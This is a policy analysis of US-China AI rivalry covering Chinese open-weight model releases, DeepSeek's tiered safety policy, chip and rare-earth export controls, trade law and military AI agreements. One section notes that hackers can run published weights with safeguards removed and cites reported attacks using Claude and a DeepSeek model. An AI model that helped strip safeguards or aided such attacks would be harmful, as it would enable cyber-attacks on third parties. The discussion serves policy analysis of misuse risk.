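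The government has favoured open source since at least its 2017 AI plan, but mostly by creating good conditions for it rather than paying for particular models. It trained engineers, supported the building of computing centres and encouraged universities to count open-source work when judging researchers. DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model attracted attention. Z.ai, by contrast, has state investors. Beijing can fairly claim some credit for the conditions, but the companies themselves appear to have decided to publish their models.

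The government also allowed these releases. Webster points out that officials could have stopped any of them, so they must have judged the risk acceptable. He thinks officials worry less than foreigners assume about dissidents using open models, because people in China go online through services that check their identity and monitor their posts. He considers cyber-attacks on Chinese targets a more likely reason for a future clampdown. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that governments should "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as a sign that Beijing had not settled how to balance the two.

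### Are the leading developers closing their models?

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, including some AI, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). It would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and could limit the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading". The draft was still a proposal in mid-November. The Straits Times' opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open AI, but was not doing so.

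Companies had already become more careful. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the ministry's draft. After the draft, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had made their newest models less able to carry out cyber-attacks. Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights.

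Alibaba's decision is the clearest case of a leading Chinese developer closing a top model, but it is not a complete change of strategy, because the company also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller models. A closed launch may also be temporary. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it sold access first and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

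DeepSeek has not closed any model, but in December 2026 it set out conditions under which it might do so, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. According to the Russian business outlet Inc., DeepSeek will assess each new model for the dangers of cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control, then place it in one of three levels.

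| Level | How the model compares in a dangerous area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | As capable as the best open models or more so, but behind the best closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly a release in stages |
| L3 | As capable as the best closed models or more so | Proof of a sufficient safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities |

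The policy rests on the idea that a new model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. That is reasonable for a single release, but the levels depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor published a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could put its own model in a lower level without having made it any safer. The strictest level may also rarely apply for now, because Chinese models have fallen further behind. In November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index of general ability and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A Chinese model could still match the American leaders in one dangerous area while trailing them overall.

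### The argument over misuse

One argument against publishing the weights of powerful models is that developers lose ways to stop misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. Anthropic did some of this when it found hackers using Claude in 2025. These measures don't work on published weights, which hackers can run on their own machines with the safeguards removed.

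Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described attacks on organisations in 14 countries by hackers who used a DeepSeek model. The case does not show how much the model helped or whether the attackers could have managed with other tools, but it makes it hard to argue that the danger is only theoretical.

Defenders of open models reply that hackers misuse closed models too, and that outside researchers can test an open model for flaws without asking its developer's permission. DeepSeek cites research, competition and independent safety checks as reasons to keep publishing weights. Security staff can also run an open model on their own network without sending confidential code to a foreign company. These benefits are real, but models well below the frontier can provide most of them, so they are a weaker argument for publishing the weights of a model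 that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

Some Chinese companies have tried a compromise by removing material on cyber-attacks from the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but said it was not perfect. A model can still learn about attacks from documents a user supplies, and much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful to a defender.

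### Dependence and censorship

The second objection is that free models will make poorer countries dependent on China. The weights alone create less dependence than a closed model does, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if Beijing bans the next one. Access to a closed American model is easier to cut off. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

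Meinhardt and colleagues note that a country using an open model through a foreign company's cloud still depends on that company. Few ministries in poorer countries could buy and maintain the chips for a model the size of R1, so many would have to rent them, perhaps from Huawei or Alibaba. They would also depend on the developer for improved versions. The October draft made this a practical concern, because a country that built its public services on Chinese models might not get later ones. Small models reduce the problem. Qwen3 comes in small versions and, by Alibaba's account, handles 119 languages.

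Downloaded Chinese models also keep their censorship, although further training can remove at least some of it. A school that installs a Chinese chatbot is unlikely to do that training, or even to know it might be needed. A local organisation that tests and adapts the model for users, as Singapore's programme can, would be a more useful protection for most of them.

The White House's 2025 action plan also favours open models, so Washington does not object to them in general. Chinese companies have released more of them than American companies have, although Meta and Nvidia released new ones in the summer of 2026.

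### Training and aid

China led the 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building and has since made several promises. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists a new centre on AI governance, which would help with capacity building, and an initiative on open-source cooperation. It also describes MAZU, a Chinese system that warns of several kinds of natural hazard. The organisers said they had "officially delivered" a version for cities, but the list gives no information on which cities received it or whether it has improved warnings.

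Ma Zhaoxu, who put China's case to the Security Council in 2025, also pledged 200 capacity-building programmes. The number alone gives recipients little idea of how much training they would get, since a two-day seminar for twenty officials and a year's course for two hundred engineers could each count as one programme.

The government published a fuller plan for cooperation on 17 July 2026, the day after it founded WAICO. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, issued the plan with other departments. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including better data, access to computing power, open-source development, practical uses of AI and digital skills. It encourages countries to build open-source communities together and calls for more support for training in developing countries.

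Access to computing power may matter most to the poorest countries, but China Daily's summary gives no figure for how much China will provide. It also gives no budget, number of trainees or list of countries, so there is nothing to measure the pledge of 200 programmes against.

The Commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries, the third such collection in three years. China Daily says the new one covers a broader range of countries and uses than the earlier ones. Some of the projects may well be valuable, but the agency that promotes the policy chose the examples, so they are not an independent count and don't show how many projects failed or how many people China has trained.

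An independent assessment would need the number of courses held, the number of people who finished them, what they did afterwards, and who paid. It would also have to separate aid from sales. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Beijing presents open models and AI infrastructure as tools of joint development in its cooperation with Africa, and that wide use of those models on Chinese-run infrastructure would bring business to Chinese companies. A programme can both help a country and win a customer, but a government that counts a cloud contract as development assistance overstates its help.

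Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, described China's 2025 action plan as a "charm offensive" meant to persuade developing countries to adopt the Chinese model. He contrasted it with the American plan, which openly aimed to win. Published evidence of China's outreach is easier to find than evidence of people it has trained.

### The American AI exports programme

Washington's alternative is to sell full packages of American technology. Trump ordered the programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited companies to apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Groups of companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

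On 16 November the department selected 33 groups, almost sixteen months after Trump's order. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Officials will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments and companies. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report on the announcement, lists the support that the selected groups will receive:

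- faster handling of applications for export licences
- priority access to federal financing
- help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments

Selection does not bring a contract, so the November announcement is evidence of companies' interest in joining, not of foreign demand for the packages. From 30 November, groups could also apply with a particular foreign deal in mind, and would need to supply only the parts the customer had asked for. This may suit poorer countries better than a complete package, since a ministry that needs an application for crop diseases may not want a new data centre.

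American and Chinese offers solve different problems for such a ministry. The American package includes chips, which a free Chinese model does not, but the ministry must pay for it, perhaps with an American loan. Chinese weights are free and the ministry can alter them, but it must find computing power elsewhere. It could also run Qwen on Nvidia chips, a combination the American programme is meant to discourage.

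Neither government's programme is a good measure of what its companies do abroad. Microsoft and IBM sold technology around the world long before the US exports programme existed. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that it could approve deals that the industry "would pursue anyway". A sale by one of the 33 groups would therefore prove that the programme had worked only if the buyer would otherwise have chosen a competitor or gone without. Beijing has a similar problem when it takes credit for Chinese open models, because the companies had commercial reasons to publish them whatever their government was promising abroad.

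## Are national-security claims being used to politicise technology trade?

In February 2025, Guo Jiakun responded to Vance by accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade. Over the next two years, both governments restricted exports in the name of security, then suspended some of those restrictions under a trade deal. Washington also asked for a share of the revenue from chips it had kept out of China as a security risk.

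Outsiders cannot see officials' motives. They can see the rules, the reasons officials gave for them and the dates on which officials dropped them.

### From chips to weapons

American officials justify the chip controls with a chain of reasoning. The latest version is in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls:

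1. A company with enough advanced chips, whether it buys or rents them, can train and run advanced AI models.
2. Those models can support military and intelligence work. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.
3. A Chinese company's models could serve the Chinese state, so its access to chips affects American security.

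BIS mostly does not state the last step. Its rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, whether or not they work with the army.

The link between chips and models is the strongest, while the link from models to weapons depends on the weapon. The best American models did better than Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack, so a lead in AI seems to bring a lead in hacking. But a drone that recognises tanks needs only a small model, which an army could train on a few ordinary chips.

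The case for linking Chinese companies to the state rests mainly on China's intelligence law, which obliges companies to cooperate. There is little public evidence that any particular company has given the army a model. However, BIS exempted chips used for commercial recommender systems, which pick videos and products for users, because it did not think they posed the same threat. This suggests officials had considered which uses are dangerous.

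### The containment argument

Beijing says the real aim is to hold China back. In November 2026, Guo said Washington was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Two weeks later, China's commerce ministry called the new rule an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026).

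The US and Chinese governments largely agree about what the BIS rule does but disagree about its purpose. BIS itself wrote that the rule would "undermine the ability of companies" in China to train advanced models on American chips.

Several American statements besides Jake Sullivan's 2022 remark about keeping a large lead support the Chinese reading. When Trump relaxed the limits on selling the powerful H200 chip to China in December 2025, he said that sales would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as part of an effort to limit China's computing power for "military and civilian purposes".

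The United States argues that civilian and military AI cannot be separated. If general skill in AI makes an army stronger, then slowing a civilian developer also slows the army. The argument is reasonable, but it has no obvious limit, because almost any Chinese advance in computing would then count as a threat. This is roughly what Chinese diplomats mean by "overstretching" national security.

### The measures of 2025 and 2026

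| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | US | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| 4 April 2025 | China | Requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| 9 April 2025 | US | Requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| 13 May 2025 | US | Drops the AI Diffusion Rule and warns companies against using Huawei's AI chips |
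| July–August 2025 | US | Allows H20 sales again |
| 30 September 2025 | US | Publishes the Affiliates Rule, extending its blacklist to subsidiaries |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Expands its rare-earth controls, including to some goods made abroad |
| 30 October 2025 | Both | Agree in Busan to a one-year truce |
| 15 January 2026 | US | Begins considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case |
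| 9 November 2026 | Both | Extend the truce on the Affiliates Rule and rare earths to 10 January 2027 |
| 19 November 2026 | US | Restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres |
| 30 November 2026 | China | Restricts exports of some advanced robots and their parts |

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost shut out, and everyone else, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced caps. Two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove it from the regulations until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that until then companies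 could not be sure which parts still applied.

On the day it dropped the rule, BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American controls, because Huawei had probably had them made with American technology and without a licence. BIS soon softened the wording to a warning about the risks. Beijing had agreed a tariff truce with Washington in Geneva the day before BIS's announcement, and accused the Americans of undermining it. It also warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. A bank in Malaysia that used Huawei's chips could therefore worry about American penalties if it kept using them and Chinese penalties if it stopped.

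BIS also added Chinese AI organisations to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive American technology. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu (now Z.ai), which it accused of helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In March BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. Despite its listing, Z.ai released its GLM-4.5 model in July.

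A company listed by BIS could avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule closed that gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026).

China's strongest counter-measure concerned rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles work at high temperatures. Estimates of China's share of world rare-earth refining range from about 70%, in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), to more than 90%, in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

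Beijing announced its first licensing requirements for rare-earth exports two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It cited national security and the need to prevent the spread of weapons. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it could not get enough magnets. Washington then told suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It lifted that order in early July, after China agreed at talks in London to speed up its rare-earth licences.

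The October controls went further, adding five elements and, according to Global Rift, reaching overseas products made with Chinese rare earths, as American rules have long done for chips. Beijing set the threshold at 0.1% of a product's value. It said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

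When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, each side suspended its newest measure for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the United States as suspending the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that it has extended this suspension to 27 January 2027.

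The truce did not cover the April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths. In November 2026, shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia's H20 chip went from security risk to bargaining counter within three months. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second, roughly 15% as many as Nvidia's H100, which kept it below the American limit.

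That limit mattered most for training. A company would not choose the H20 to train a large model, but it was a good chip for running one. A model must read through its weights for each piece of text it produces, so the speed of the chip's memory often matters more than the speed of its arithmetic. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H100 about 3.35, so the H20 can read 70 gigabytes of weights about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times.

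On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had no licence, so these sales stopped.

| Quarter ending | What Nvidia reported about the H20 |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | Sales of $4.6 billion before the restriction, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and orders |
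| 27 July 2025 | No sales to China; Nvidia had expected the restriction to cost it about $8 billion in sales |
| 26 October 2025 | Sales of about $50 million, after Washington had allowed them again |

Nvidia said in mid-July that the government had promised to grant licences. Officials gave several reasons. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Huawei could already make comparable chips and that a ban would hand it the market. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also said the administration had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it a negotiating chip, although in June he had told senators that Washington was not exchanging chips for rare earths.

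In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law forbids fees for licence applications, so lawyers doubted that the deal was legal. Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

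The government stood to gain little. Nvidia had hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October, and a 15% share of that would have been $300 million to $750 million. It sold $50 million, and 15% of that would be $7.5 million.

By then the Chinese government was the obstacle to H20 sales. On 31 July the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden features that would let an outsider track it or shut it down. The regulator cited American politicians who wanted advanced chips to report their location, and unnamed American experts who had said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature.

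The bill those politicians had introduced in May would have required location checks. In one method, a server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check does not read a customer's data or switch anything off, but a customer might still worry about what the maker could add later in a software update.

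Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. The CAC published no evidence that such features existed. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips to catch smugglers. The devices were not in the chips themselves, but they made Chinese suspicion easier to understand.

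Officials in China then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended some Chinese officials. It also reported that in September the CAC told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, although the CAC had not publicly alleged a backdoor in that chip. The backdoor inquiry therefore looks like part of a wider effort to move Chinese companies to domestic chips. Washington's conduct that spring had given Beijing good reason to do this, since a supplier that can cut off sales overnight is a risk even if its chips are safe.

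### The H200, and where sales stand

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", their speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number they process. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's 2,400. Since 2023 BIS had presumed it would deny licences to sell China data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales of chips scoring up to 21,000.

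A seller had to show that exports would not reduce supplies to American customers, and had to keep shipments to China below half the quantity it sold for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

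The testing requirement also let Washington collect its share without taxing an export. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to import them into the United States for testing, which incurred a 25% tariff. Nvidia could not avoid the tariff by shipping to China from another country, because BIS still presumptively denied licences for such shipments, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

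Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If the tariff had applied to the full sale price of all of them, the US government would have collected about $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had restricted imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

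Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips were already there. Running at full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting rule, in about two days. In practice they would have to be linked in very large data centres and would run much more slowly, but this is still a great deal of computing power for a government to license after arguing that such power threatens national security.

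Washington never approved Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China. In November 2026 Trump suggested to Fox News that it might do so in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. BIS has not written a rule that keeps China a fixed distance behind, though such a rule would at least be predictable.

Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them legally in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

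The November rule is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H200s provide. A Chinese company can still rent enough for modest work, but performing 10²⁶ operations on that many chips would take more than four years at full speed. BIS also requires licences for chips going to the four Asian countries and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling to China, but it exempts American-owned companies there if the supplier reports the sale. American companies are easier for Washington to supervise, and the exemption helps them compete with local data centres.

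US agencies disagreed about the rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS now claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

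### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Some of the best evidence that US chip controls constrained Chinese AI companies comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company but the bans on advanced chips were. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He explained that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his own used most of its chips to serve customers.

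Domestic chips have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a third of the number of H200s later held in Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that August that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's for training after technical failures.

DeepSeek is also the best-known evidence on the other side. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 export rules. American critics took this as proof that the controls had failed, and supporters replied that DeepSeek had bought the chips legally before Washington restricted their export in October 2023. The 2022 rules were too loose to stop DeepSeek, so its success is weak evidence of how well the later ones work.

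Chip smuggling and rental weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The controls may also have helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

In November 2026 the best Chinese models were still well behind the best American ones. The controls are probably one cause, but American companies also spend far more on data centres, and no one can know how the past four years would have gone without the rules. Some of the current chip shortage is Beijing's choice, since it could let the chips in from Hong Kong. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers without stopping them. It is harder to show whether that delay has made the United States safer,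 because no public study measures what the Chinese army would have built with more chips.

### A test for both governments

A security measure is more credible if the government names the harm it wants to prevent and fits the measure to that harm, without leaving obvious gaps or restricting many harmless activities. It is also more credible if the government keeps the measure in place for as long as the harm lasts and does not give it up in return for trade concessions or money.

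| Measure | Names a harm | Fits the harm | Stays stable | Not for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement for the H20 | Yes: Chinese supercomputers | Mostly | No: reversed after three months | No: linked to magnets, then to revenue |
| US Affiliates Rule | Yes: evasion through subsidiaries | Yes | No: suspended after six weeks | No: exchanged for rare earths |
| US limit on foreign data centres | Yes: military and intelligence uses | Mostly | Too early to say | Too early to say |
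| China's April 2025 rare-earth licences | Only in general terms | Partly | Yes | Partly: faster approvals exchanged for chip-design software |
| China's October 2025 controls | Yes: military uses | Poorly | No: suspended after a month | No: exchanged for the Affiliates Rule |
| China's action against the H20 | Yes: backdoors | No evidence published | Yes, and widened to other chips | No public sign of a sale |

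Neither government does well on the last two conditions. Washington is better at naming a harm and fitting its rules to it, partly because BIS publishes long explanations. But its limits have changed so much that the explanations are no longer consistent with each other. In April 2025 officials blocked a chip that scored half the general limit. Nine months later they were willing to license chips that scored more than four times as much.

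China's April export-licensing rules look more like a security policy than its October controls do. The April rules cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in missiles, and Beijing has kept them in place through the truce. But it announced them two days after Trump's tariffs and applied them to every country, and they hurt carmakers as well as arms manufacturers. The October controls gave Beijing power over foreign factories that used even tiny amounts of Chinese metals. Chinese officials object to American rules with the same reach, calling them "long-arm jurisdiction".

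The robot controls of November 2026 are too new to judge. Beijing cited national security for them, and hours later Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China and accused Beijing of having "weaponised" rare earths, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

This does not show that the risks were invented, because governments often bargain with things they believe are dangerous. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey. The magnets Washington wanted in 2025 go into missiles and fighter aircraft, so a shortage would have been a security problem too. An official could honestly decide that losing the magnets was worse than letting listed Chinese companies buy through their subsidiaries for another year.

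This reply works well for the Busan exchange but less well for the H20. If officials had decided by July that the chip was safe to sell, they did not need the 15% share of revenue, and if they still thought it dangerous, the payment did nothing to reduce the danger of a Chinese supercomputer. Sacks's argument about Huawei could explain a real change of mind between April and July. The simplest reading of the record is that the administration thought the risk was real but small enough to bargain over, which for Beijing is close to an admission that security claims are being used politically.

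The same reasoning applies to China. Beijing may sincerely want to keep its metals out of American weapons, but by suspending the October controls it showed that it wanted relief from the Affiliates Rule more.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from restricting exports by any means other than duties, taxes or charges, so both chip licences and rare-earth licences need an exception. The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, has one in Article XXI. It lets a government take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns one of three subjects:

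- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment
- a war or "other emergency in international relations"

Washington has long read "it considers" as leaving the whole decision to each government. WTO judges disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russia's limits on goods from Ukraine crossing its territory. They held that a government may largely decide for itself what is necessary, but that judges can check whether an emergency exists and whether the government is acting in good faith. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency.

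In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels rejected the United States' national-security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong case, the panel accepted that relations were tense but noted that the two sides still cooperated and traded in many areas. A panel could say the same about Washington and Beijing in 2026, after three meetings between Trump and Xi and the creation of a joint Board of Trade. Washington might do better by arguing that the chips supply China's army, although it would then have to explain the sales of H200s to internet companies.

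Beijing would also have trouble defending its export controls at the WTO. In 2014 it lost a case there over its rare-earth export quotas, which it had justified as conservation. It could now cite security to justify its licensing rules, but the October controls covered civilian goods made in countries with which it had no dispute.

Neither government is likely to receive a final ruling from the World Trade Organization (WTO). China filed a complaint there about the chip controls in December 2022, but three years later the case had not reached a panel of judges. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, so the court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing, as Washington did over steel and Hong Kong.

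## What do the two governments agree on about weapons and catastrophic risk?

While they argued over chips, the US and China both kept saying that humans must stay in charge of the most dangerous uses of AI. In 2024 their leaders reached an understanding about nuclear weapons, and in 2026, according to the US, a broader one about military operations. Neither understanding includes a way to verify compliance. Both governments have stayed out of several wider agreements on military AI.

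### Summits and votes on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The United States and China both endorsed its call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text.

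Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the declaration, and that the United States and China both declined. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted responsible limits but did not want to accept them unless its rivals did too.

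In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state has a vote, approved one resolution on autonomous weapons and another on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
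| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| UN committee vote on AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The American voting record changed more than the Chinese one. The United States had voted for a similar resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, under Biden. It has long argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, so a new treaty is unnecessary. China has abstained on such resolutions for several years. It says the right forum is the group of experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The United States and Russia also prefer that group, and any one of the three can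 block its decisions.

The vote on nuclear command is harder to interpret, because both governments accept the main idea behind the resolution. Its sponsors were concerned about AI in the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders, and wanted nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of them. The Biden administration promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can keep that promise and still object to other countries examining its most secret systems, which is probably partly why no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

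Keeping a human in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. He had minutes to decide, and he distrusted the system partly because it was new. An officer who had watched an AI system give correct warnings for years might not doubt a false one, even though he would still be in the loop.

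Other governments think autonomous weapons are already a problem. At the Security Council debate in September 2025, Klare reports, Pakistan's defence minister said his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. Whether he is right depends on what counts as autonomous, which governments do not agree on.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

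A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, defines autonomous weapons broadly, as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most new designs.

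China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, its diplomats listed five features of the weapons they were concerned about:

- a payload large enough to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
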